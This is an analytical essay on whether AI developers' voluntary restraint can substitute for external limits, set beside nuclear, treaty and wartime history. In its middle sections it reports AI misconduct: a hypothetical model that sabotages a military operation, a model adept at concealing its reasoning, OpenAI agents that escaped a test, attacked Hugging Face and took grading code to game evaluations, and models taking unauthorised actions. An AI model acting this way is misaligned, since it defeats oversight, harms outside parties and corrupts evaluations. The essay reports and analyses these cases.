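The number of accounts a company bans does not show how common misuse is. Suppose a company with 100 million accounts bans 1,000 of them for misuse. If it catches half of the accounts involved in misuse, there are 2,000 of them, or one in 50,000. If it catches 1%, there are 100,000, or one in 1,000. If bans double the next year, there may be twice as much misuse, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it. One operator may also hold dozens of accounts, or move to an open-weight model after a ban and drop out of the count.

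An outside auditor with access to the data could better estimate the number of misusers by comparing two detection methods. Suppose one method finds 60 misusers and another, which works in an unrelated way, finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's 60, so it probably finds about half of all misusers, which suggests a total of about 100. The estimate will be too low if some misusers are careful enough to avoid both methods, and those are probably the most dangerous.

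### Character as restraint inside the tool

Filters work best against harms that someone has foreseen. A developer can also try to train a general tendency to behave well, which might carry over to situations that nobody wrote a rule for. This tendency resembles a person's internal restraint, but for the user it is an external limit that the developer chose.

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define character as the stable dispositions that shape how an agent deals with ethically significant situations. They argue that AI systems will soon advise leaders, draft laws and run whole organisations, so small differences in character could have enormous effects. They compare AI companies to an employer who chooses the personalities of humanity's entire future workforce. In one of their examples, a member of a doomsday cult orders DNA samples and laboratory equipment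 from several suppliers, and an AI that manages a company's deliveries notices the pattern. The AI does nothing if its developer trained it only to do its job, but it alerts the authorities if it was trained to be a good citizen.

They don't conclude that an AI should always put its own ethical judgement first. In another example, a model decides that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president then calls the model a dangerous ideological weapon, and the armed forces switch to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions.

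The main counterargument, which MacAskill and Davidson take seriously, is that today's choices about AI character won't last or won't matter much. Companies compete for customers and military contracts, and may have to build whatever those buyers want. Users also decide what the AI works on. Someone determined to seize power will ignore the AI's objections, work around them or retrain it.

They reply that these pressures leave developers considerable freedom. There may be only a few leading companies, and the existing ones give their models noticeably different characters. Users often have no fixed idea of what they want, so an assistant can influence how they think about a question such as how to vote. Early choices may also last because they shape what the public expects. People used to assistants with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with anything legal, while people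 used to obedient assistants may resent a refusal.

Their best reply concerns rare emergencies, such as a constitutional crisis. Because these are rare, customers don't choose an assistant for how it would behave in one, so a developer can train it to behave well at almost no commercial cost. But the same rarity means that nobody will have seen the model in a real crisis before it matters. The reply about undecided users is also sound, but it doesn't help with determined wrongdoers, whom a substitute for restraint has to stop.

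Developers also have to be able to produce the character they want, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Since advising someone else is quite different from facing the dilemma, the models seemed to have learned something fairly general. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why). Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on the test but not on separate audits.

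Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found one kind of training that failed to carry over. But if poor generalisation is common, a good score on a familiar test is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a coup or a war.

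Tests of AI models also face Glaucon's problem of telling a just man from one who wants a good reputation. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The company's monitoring found no deliberate long-term deception, but that finding is less reliable if the model is good at hiding such behaviour.

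### When nobody is left to refuse

An AI's character matters more if it replaces people who could have refused. In 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered the special forces unit Alpha Group to storm the Russian White House, where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused and the coup collapsed. MacAskill and Davidson use this example, along with Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 not to report what turned out to be a false missile alert, to show how much can depend on one subordinate.

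Replacing many people with copies of one model also makes the decisions involved more alike. Suppose a coup needs 50 people, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If 50 copies of a model with the same 10% chance of refusing replace them, and all the copies respond in the same way, the chance is only 10%. Real soldiers influence each other, so the figure for people would be lower than 99.5%, but they rarely all make the same decision.

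This uniformity could also be an advantage. If a developer trained the model to refuse such orders 99.9% of the time, every copy would refuse them more reliably than most armies would. But anyone who controlled the training could remove this restraint from every copy at once, whereas a general who wants disloyal soldiers has to win them over one by one.

Rules for the model can leave gaps as well. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who tells an AI to build a new AI regiment that is loyal only to him and able to break the law. The AI itself obeys the law, but no rule forbids it from creating other AIs that don't, so it carries out the order. A model that better understood the purpose of its rules might recognise the coup, refuse and report him.

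People lose a safeguard in this way only if AI takes over the work. A government could keep the safeguard by requiring a human to carry out certain steps, such as ordering troops to fire, even when a machine would be faster. Such a rule would preserve the opportunity to refuse, but it couldn't make anyone take it.

### A constitution without an outside enforcer

Anthropic's constitution covers some of these cases. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy who has helped design outside oversight at Meta, praises the thought behind the document but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it. If the company abandoned its principles, it could retrain Claude to approve of whatever it did.

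The essay compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who supported religious tolerance and the abolition of torture. His reforms depended on him, since nothing bound his successors to his values. A company's values may similarly change with a new chief executive, a takeover or pressure from shareholders. Real constitutions are designed to survive such changes by dividing power and deterring its abuse, as Madison recommended.

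As a first step, the essay proposes an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to Anthropic's safety tests and internal discussions. The board could delay a release by 90 days for an independent review, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. Anthropic must not be able to dismiss the board or change its contract on its own, but the board needn't be a government body. A company afraid of falling behind could promise to accept such a board once its main rivals did too.

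This would make the safeguards more independent of the people who run the company. But a 90-day delay wouldn't help much if the company were misusing a model internally, unless the board could also stop internal use. The essay concedes that no outside body yet has the technical competence to evaluate frontier models. The choice of members would also matter, since a board of the company's friends might never use its power.

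MacAskill and Davidson suggest a different remedy, which they call compromise alignment. Developers would decide in advance how an AI should behave in a crisis, get a broad coalition of powerful groups to agree, and let others verify that the finished model follows the agreement. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* illustrates the benefit with a head of state who gives an order that may be illegal. If a company had written the AI's constitution alone and never tested it on such a case, nobody would know what the systems in the army and police would do, and that uncertainty would worsen the crisis. Both parties and the military would know what to expect if they had helped write and test the constitution.

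Agreeing on the rules in advance would make it harder for a developer to change them quietly, because the other groups would have a reason to object. But a broad coalition may agree only on what suits its most powerful members, and a government that helps to write the rules may ask for an exception for itself. Compliance will also be difficult to verify as long as training often changes a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. Inspectors could confirm that a company had trained its model on the agreed text and still not know how the model would respond to a real order.

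## The record of AI developers left to limit themselves

AI developers make many decisions that no law or outside body controls. They have made promises to governments, held back models that worried them, and at times gone ahead when their staff objected. These decisions are the most direct evidence of how much restraint developers have, though developers themselves supply much of that evidence.

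### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models in search of flaws, to share information about dangers, and to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. The White House set no penalties and assigned nobody to check whether the companies kept their promises.

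In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' compliance themselves. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

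The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven got zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9% in one place, but only 17% fits the individual scores they describe.) It would be alarming if that many companies really left their weights unprotected, because a thief who copies a closed model can run it without the developer's filters.

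But a zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. Apart from one commitment about public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish anything, and publishing details of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Suppose 12 of the 16 companies had good protections and only 3 of those 12 described them. The score would be 19%, although 75% of the companies had kept the promise. Some companies also had few weights to protect, because they mostly don't develop models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published evidence for two of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

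High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half the companies had no models that produce either, and most of those companies passed automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes child sexual exploitation impossible to detect there. The scores also don't measure whether a company did anything it wouldn't have done without the promise.

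A high score on the audit does little to guarantee a company's good conduct later. OpenAI scored highly, but in July 2026, 19 months after the audit's cut-off date, its agents broke into another company's systems. One of the five points OpenAI missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams.

### Models held back

A company's restraint is easier to believe when the company gives something up for it and someone else can check it. Four decisions from 2026 differ considerably in both respects.

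| Decision | Cost to the company | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations (April) | About nine weeks of general sales | Government agencies and other early users |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A release planned for October | Mainly OpenAI's own staff |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | At least six weeks in a close race | Staff, and perhaps embedded evaluators |
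| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research (November) | Up to 14 days of the new model's help each time | Staff, and perhaps embedded evaluators |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. Before anyone outside the company could use it, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It later gave government partners access, so outsiders could test whether the danger was real. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. The restriction probably also brought some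 commercial benefit, since withholding a model as too dangerous to sell helps advertise the next one. Anthropic launched a public model of the same class on 9 June.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge from outside, because the company chose the standard and ran the tests, and few outsiders could tell whether it had set the standard in the right place. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Shelving the model was a sacrifice, since OpenAI had already paid to train it, but customers had to wait only a month or so longer for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

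Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, moving the start of pre-training for its next generation of models from November to January. The company plans to use the time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. More than 100 staff, including several of the most senior people in charge of making models more capable, are moving to safety and security work. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

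Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic can still sell its existing models during the delay, so it loses less income than it would from a withdrawal.

The 14-day wait is a small version of the speed limit that Amodei wants Congress to impose, which would start at 60 to 90 days. Under the earlier formula for waiting periods, a 14-day wait delays the next model by 7 days if the new model doubles the speed of research. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. To check that Anthropic is observing it, someone would need to see which models its researchers use each day. Embedded evaluators might be able to do this, and Amodei writes that the company has begun working with some, but it let them in voluntarily.

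Some pauses came only after something had gone wrong. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts Anthropic's delay, which Amodei described as proactive, with one at OpenAI in September. OpenAI put off training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic had also been forced to pause some training earlier, after Claude took unauthorised actions, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Such criteria make it harder for impatient managers to end a pause early.

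Basu reports that Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market flotation, which was worth more to the company than a few weeks of sales, until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it was unlikely to be short of money to compete with other developers.

Amodei argues that one company's restraint changes how its rivals behave. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This "race to the top", as he calls it, can spread practices that recruits notice and like. It works through the rivals' self-interest, so it doesn't depend on their restraint. But Amodei concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds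 up the whole field.

### Warnings that OpenAI's executives set aside

Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests meant to measure what the models could do and keep them safe. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions in response.

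In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged messages on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, five agents went on to run commands on the company's own research computers, change evaluation settings and obtain private grading code. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that OpenAI effectively lost control of its technology in this episode.

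Closer monitoring might catch agents early when they organise themselves on a message board, so the two employees had identified a relevant weakness. But nobody has shown that the measures they wanted would have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI disputes the suggestion that it neglects safety. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese retelling of the New York Times article, reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety concern seriously and acts at once when outside researchers report a flaw, but admitted that it needs to improve faster. Some of those researchers, who had found flaws that let them read employees' messages, internal code and ChatGPT users' conversations, say OpenAI at first brushed them off. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had also raised security concerns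 before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

The two employees showed internal restraint. They saw a danger, said so, and were ready to accept a later release, but they had no power to stop the tests. A company can employ many careful people and still behave carelessly if the people who set the deadlines can overrule them. An outside rule could help by giving such employees someone else to go to, or by requiring a safety officer's signature before a test begins.

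An OpenAI agent had already breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California's reporting rule wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't require developers to notify a foreign government when their agents enter its systems.

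Other developers have had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally left them with internet access, though they did not technically escape. Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of models attacking outside systems. OpenAI has disclosed the most cases, more than ten. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blames poor controls and careless training at OpenAI, but doesn't think the other companies are much better.

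Both companies have since automated part of their response. Fortune (2026) describes a tool at OpenAI that alerts safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's version blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. These self-imposed restrictions don't depend on a manager's willingness to miss a deadline at the critical moment, although the same managers can still change the settings beforehand.

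### How promises to pause changed

Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. In the first version of its framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, except in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state racing ahead recklessly.

Later promises depended more on what rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and it promised to announce any such change publicly. In its own 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some measures for the industry as a whole and made its adoption of them depend partly on whether others adopted them.

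Anthropic followed in early 2026 with a third version of its policy. While the company is ahead of its rivals, it will delay a dangerous model until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has lost its lead. If it isn't ahead, it no longer promises to stop alone. Futurism quotes the company's reasoning that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also argued that its safety research would fall out of date if it stopped building frontier models.

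This argument holds only if rivals would barely react if one developer stopped. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint made a catastrophe less likely, partly because its rivals slowed down too, but they could speed up instead if the prize was small. Anthropic may be right about its own situation, but a company that wants to continue has an interest in believing that stopping would do no good.

Supporters of these frameworks relied only partly on companies keeping their promises. They also hoped that legislators would find it easier to require a precaution that many companies had already adopted voluntarily. This has partly happened, since California and New York now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But a company can avoid breaking its framework by rewriting it before doing something the old version ruled out. Developers weakened their promises to pause around the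 time a pause began to look like a real possibility, which is when those promises would have been most useful.

A policy's wording isn't a reliable guide to what a company will do, either. Anthropic announced its six-week delay several months after dropping the stricter promise. Its leaders' judgement seems to have mattered more than the text, and other leaders could decide differently under the same policy.

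### Anthropic and the US defence department

In 2026 a public authority put heavy pressure on Anthropic to remove limits that the company had set for itself. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the defence department worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control.

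In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The department argued that a private company should have no veto over military decisions. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said such decisions belong to the president and the American people rather than to "unelected tech executives". The department was asking only for lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He said its leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit, which would be impractical in combat.

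Anthropic replied that Congress hadn't written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. It also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Both arguments have some force. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a military that has to ask its suppliers which lawful orders it may carry out is not fully under civilian control. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date, and a company that knows its product's faults has good reason not to sell it for every purpose. A customer who dislikes the terms can normally buy from someone else.

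On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label the same day and barred every military contractor from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence.

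Two courts, applying different laws, have since disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair procedure. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally applied the label, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

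In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Thayer (2026) argues against the ruling on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

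On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in a separate case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from doing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

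For now the Department of Defense can keep Claude out of its systems. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence of restraint, because the company risked far more than the $200 million contract. But it was a weak limit on the military. The two prohibitions existed only in a contract, and Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or enforce the terms technically. They also bound only one supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at about the time of the break. That agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to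 his staff. He was criticising a rival, and outsiders can't easily check which of them was right.

A disagreement over contract terms was enough to make the armed forces switch suppliers. Claude hadn't sabotaged anything, unlike the model in MacAskill and Davidson's imagined case.

The government's conduct also bears on how independent external limits would be. The officials who would enforce an American AI law work for an administration that penalised Anthropic for being too restrictive. Within weeks, some of the administration's agencies were discussing the use of Mythos with the company. Courts can restrain such officials, and a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction within a month. But her full ruling took six months, and the courts have not yet settled the dispute.

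### What companies choose to disclose

Much of this history is public because a company decided to publish it, and companies have more reason to announce a risky step they declined to take than one they took that happened to turn out well. Suppose developers held back 5 times in a year and went ahead 50 times. If they announced all 5 cases of restraint and only 2 of the others became known, the public record would show restraint in 5 of 7 cases, when the true figure was 5 of 55. Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers.

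Other evidence reached the public without a company's permission. The New York Times saw the employees' emails, and Hugging Face, as a victim, had its own reasons to investigate. The lawsuits over the defence contract made public emails and sworn statements from both sides, so outsiders know more about that dispute than about any of the delayed models. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July attack may produce similar evidence. But leaks and lawsuits have the opposite bias, since a company's quiet decision not to train a model gives nobody a reason to sue.

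A biased sample can still refute a sweeping claim, because one exception is enough, as with Glaucon's premise. The claim that AI companies never give up anything for safety is false if even one of the sacrifices they made in 2026 was sincere. The opposite claim, that responsible companies can be left to police themselves, has to be tested against the emails at OpenAI.

No case in the sample severely tested the companies' restraint, however. The delays lasted weeks or a few months, and the companies expected to remain competitive afterwards. None of them has yet stopped long enough for a rival to overtake it permanently, so nobody knows whether any of them would.

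Some of the people closest to the decisions doubt that voluntary limits are enough. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. After announcing what Anthropic would do voluntarily, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

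## Case histories from nuclear, biological and chemical technology

Governments made laws and treaties about dangerous technologies long before they worried about AI, and scientists and companies made promises about them too. Some of these limits held for decades, and others failed almost at once. Because different cases had different limits in place, comparing them gives some idea of what each limit contributed.

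### Scarce uranium and the people who count it

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split and release particles that split more atoms. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235, and bomb designers usually want about 90%. The rest is chemically almost identical and only about 1% heavier, so separating the two takes a large, specialised plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a rough measure of what a first bomb might require. Even a plant that wasted nothing would need about 3,600 kilograms of natural uranium (25 / 0.007) to get that much. The alternative is plutonium, which requires a reactor to produce it and a second plant to extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel.

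This scarcity is a natural limit, and it is why nobody has had to live in Bostrom's world of "easy nukes". Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors in. The inspectors' job is manageable because the material is rare and comes from a small number of large plants. They could do very little if a bomb needed only sand and a battery. Scarcity and inspection complement each other, and today only nine states have the bomb, although many more could have built one.

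Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the difficulty of enriching uranium stops a determined government for good. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran moved more slowly, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes it as having become a threshold state, able to produce a bomb fairly soon after deciding to. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, so the difficulty of enrichment can only delay such a state. The remaining restraints are the government's own choice not to build a bomb and its fear of the consequences. Iran's programme was exposed to military attack because the country did not yet have a bomb to deter one.

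In August 1945, a shortage of atomic bombs was almost the only limit on their use by the United States. It had no treaty to obey, no rival that could retaliate in kind and no tradition of leaving the weapon unused. It had two bombs ready and dropped them three days apart. The shortage limited how many cities it could destroy that week but did not affect its willingness to destroy them.

### Coded locks on warheads

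By about 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with its allies in Europe. An inspection team found aircraft on runways in Germany and Turkey, loaded with working nuclear weapons and with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry told the team he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the team, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

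A permissive action link is a switch that keeps a nuclear warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) dates the order to install these locks to June 1962 and says the original motive was control over allies. The locks were also meant to guard against thieves and rogue American officers. One general later admitted that he had worried about the stability of his superior, Thomas Power, who ran the Strategic Air Command and could have launched its weapons under certain conditions.

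The earliest locks were mechanical, with three digits. Later ones take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Suppose a six-digit lock allowed ten guesses. A thief would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. A clever thief would try to bypass the lock instead, as a car thief bypasses an ignition switch. Designers therefore buried the later locks deep inside the warhead and made any tampering disable it, so that only the weapons factory could repair it. They believed that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code.

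American commanders resisted the locks for years. They accepted them partly because locked weapons are safer to move, so they could scatter their weapons in a crisis to protect them from attack. A good built-in restriction can encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid, and something similar happened when Anthropic released Fable 5 on the basis of its filters. Installation was also slow. During a 1974 armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the American defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks and that some local commanders wanted them. The work took another two years.

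According to a well-known story, the Air Force set the secret code for its long-range missiles to eight zeros. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Bellovin cautions that the story confuses permissive action links with other systems for controlling a launch. If the story is true of those other systems, it shows how the people responsible for a limit can undo it without changing the hardware.

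War on the Rocks explains that American nuclear controls concentrate on preventing unauthorised use before the president gives an order. A lock can therefore replace the restraint of a pilot, a thief or a general. But even a perfect lock would leave the president, like the developer of a model trained to refuse, free to decide.

### Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked satellite warnings of a nuclear attack. An alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. At the time, Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn might be cover for an invasion.

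Petrov judged the alarm false and took no action. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he later told the Washington Post, in an interview that the National Security Archive has preserved. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives two further reasons: he distrusted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the sun, the satellite and the Montana missile fields had briefly lined up, and high clouds had probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

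Petrov's story falls short of proving that one man's conscience prevented a nuclear war, though people often tell it that way. The broadcaster RFE/RL says Petrov had orders to pass the warning on, but Forden and colleagues describe his job as deciding whether warnings were valid, in which case he was doing it well. They also think the system may have alerted the General Staff automatically, and say it is unclear who could have ordered a launch at the time. Several people above Petrov might have hesitated too. His reasons were mostly about evidence, so an equally decent officer who trusted the new satellites might have reported an attack.

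The institution gave Petrov little help. It had rushed a faulty system into service, and by Petrov's account investigators later tried to blame him rather than admit it. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same missile fields with a second satellite from a different angle, so that a reflection could not fool both. This strengthened the external limit, but only after the country had needed it. Until then, safety depended on having someone in the room who could doubt the machine and was willing to act on that doubt.

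### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear of retaliation, which is an external limit because it works even on leaders with no scruples. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) points to wars against opponents without nuclear weapons, where deterrence can't explain the restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor did Britain in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted failure in Afghanistan without using them.

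Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed against using nuclear weapons first, meaning a shared belief that doing so is wrong and not merely a habit of not using them. She traces American decisions through four cases: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. She concludes that the taboo made use less likely, but she doesn't say that it explains most of the restraint, and she thinks luck played a part.

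*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) describes a history that makes it harder to dismiss the taboo against using nuclear weapons as merely self-interest. In the 1950s, American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary ones. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. The American government opposed any ban, and much of the pressure for one came from protest movements, the United Nations and countries without the bomb. There is still no treaty binding the nuclear powers never to use nuclear weapons.

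But it is very hard to establish why something didn't happen, as Tannenwald herself says. Leaders also had practical reasons to hold back, including a shortage of bombs in the early years and a fear of what other states would do later. They also came close to using the weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) reports that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and that in 1961 advisers gave President Kennedy a plan for the Berlin crisis whose last phase was general nuclear war.

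### Asking Americans about a nuclear strike

If the nuclear taboo is a deep moral conviction, ordinary people should reject a nuclear strike even when it would be useful. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this with an invented news story about a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory in Syria. Only about a fifth of the Americans they surveyed preferred nuclear missiles when conventional ones were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, but about half did when the nuclear missiles were twice as likely to succeed. Those who objected seemed to worry mainly that other countries would follow the example and use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

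The next experiment made the moral cost much higher. In July 2015 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a story modelled on the choice that President Truman faced in 1945. Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier, and the war that followed has reached a stalemate. The president can march on Tehran, at a cost of 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) gives the share who preferred each kind of bombing to the march:

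| Attack on the Iranian city | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 47.7% |

The difference between the first two rows, about 11 percentage points, is the best measure of the taboo because only the type of weapon changes. So the word "nuclear" puts some people off, but far too few to produce a majority against the strike. About 59% said they would support a president who ordered either nuclear attack, whatever their own preference.

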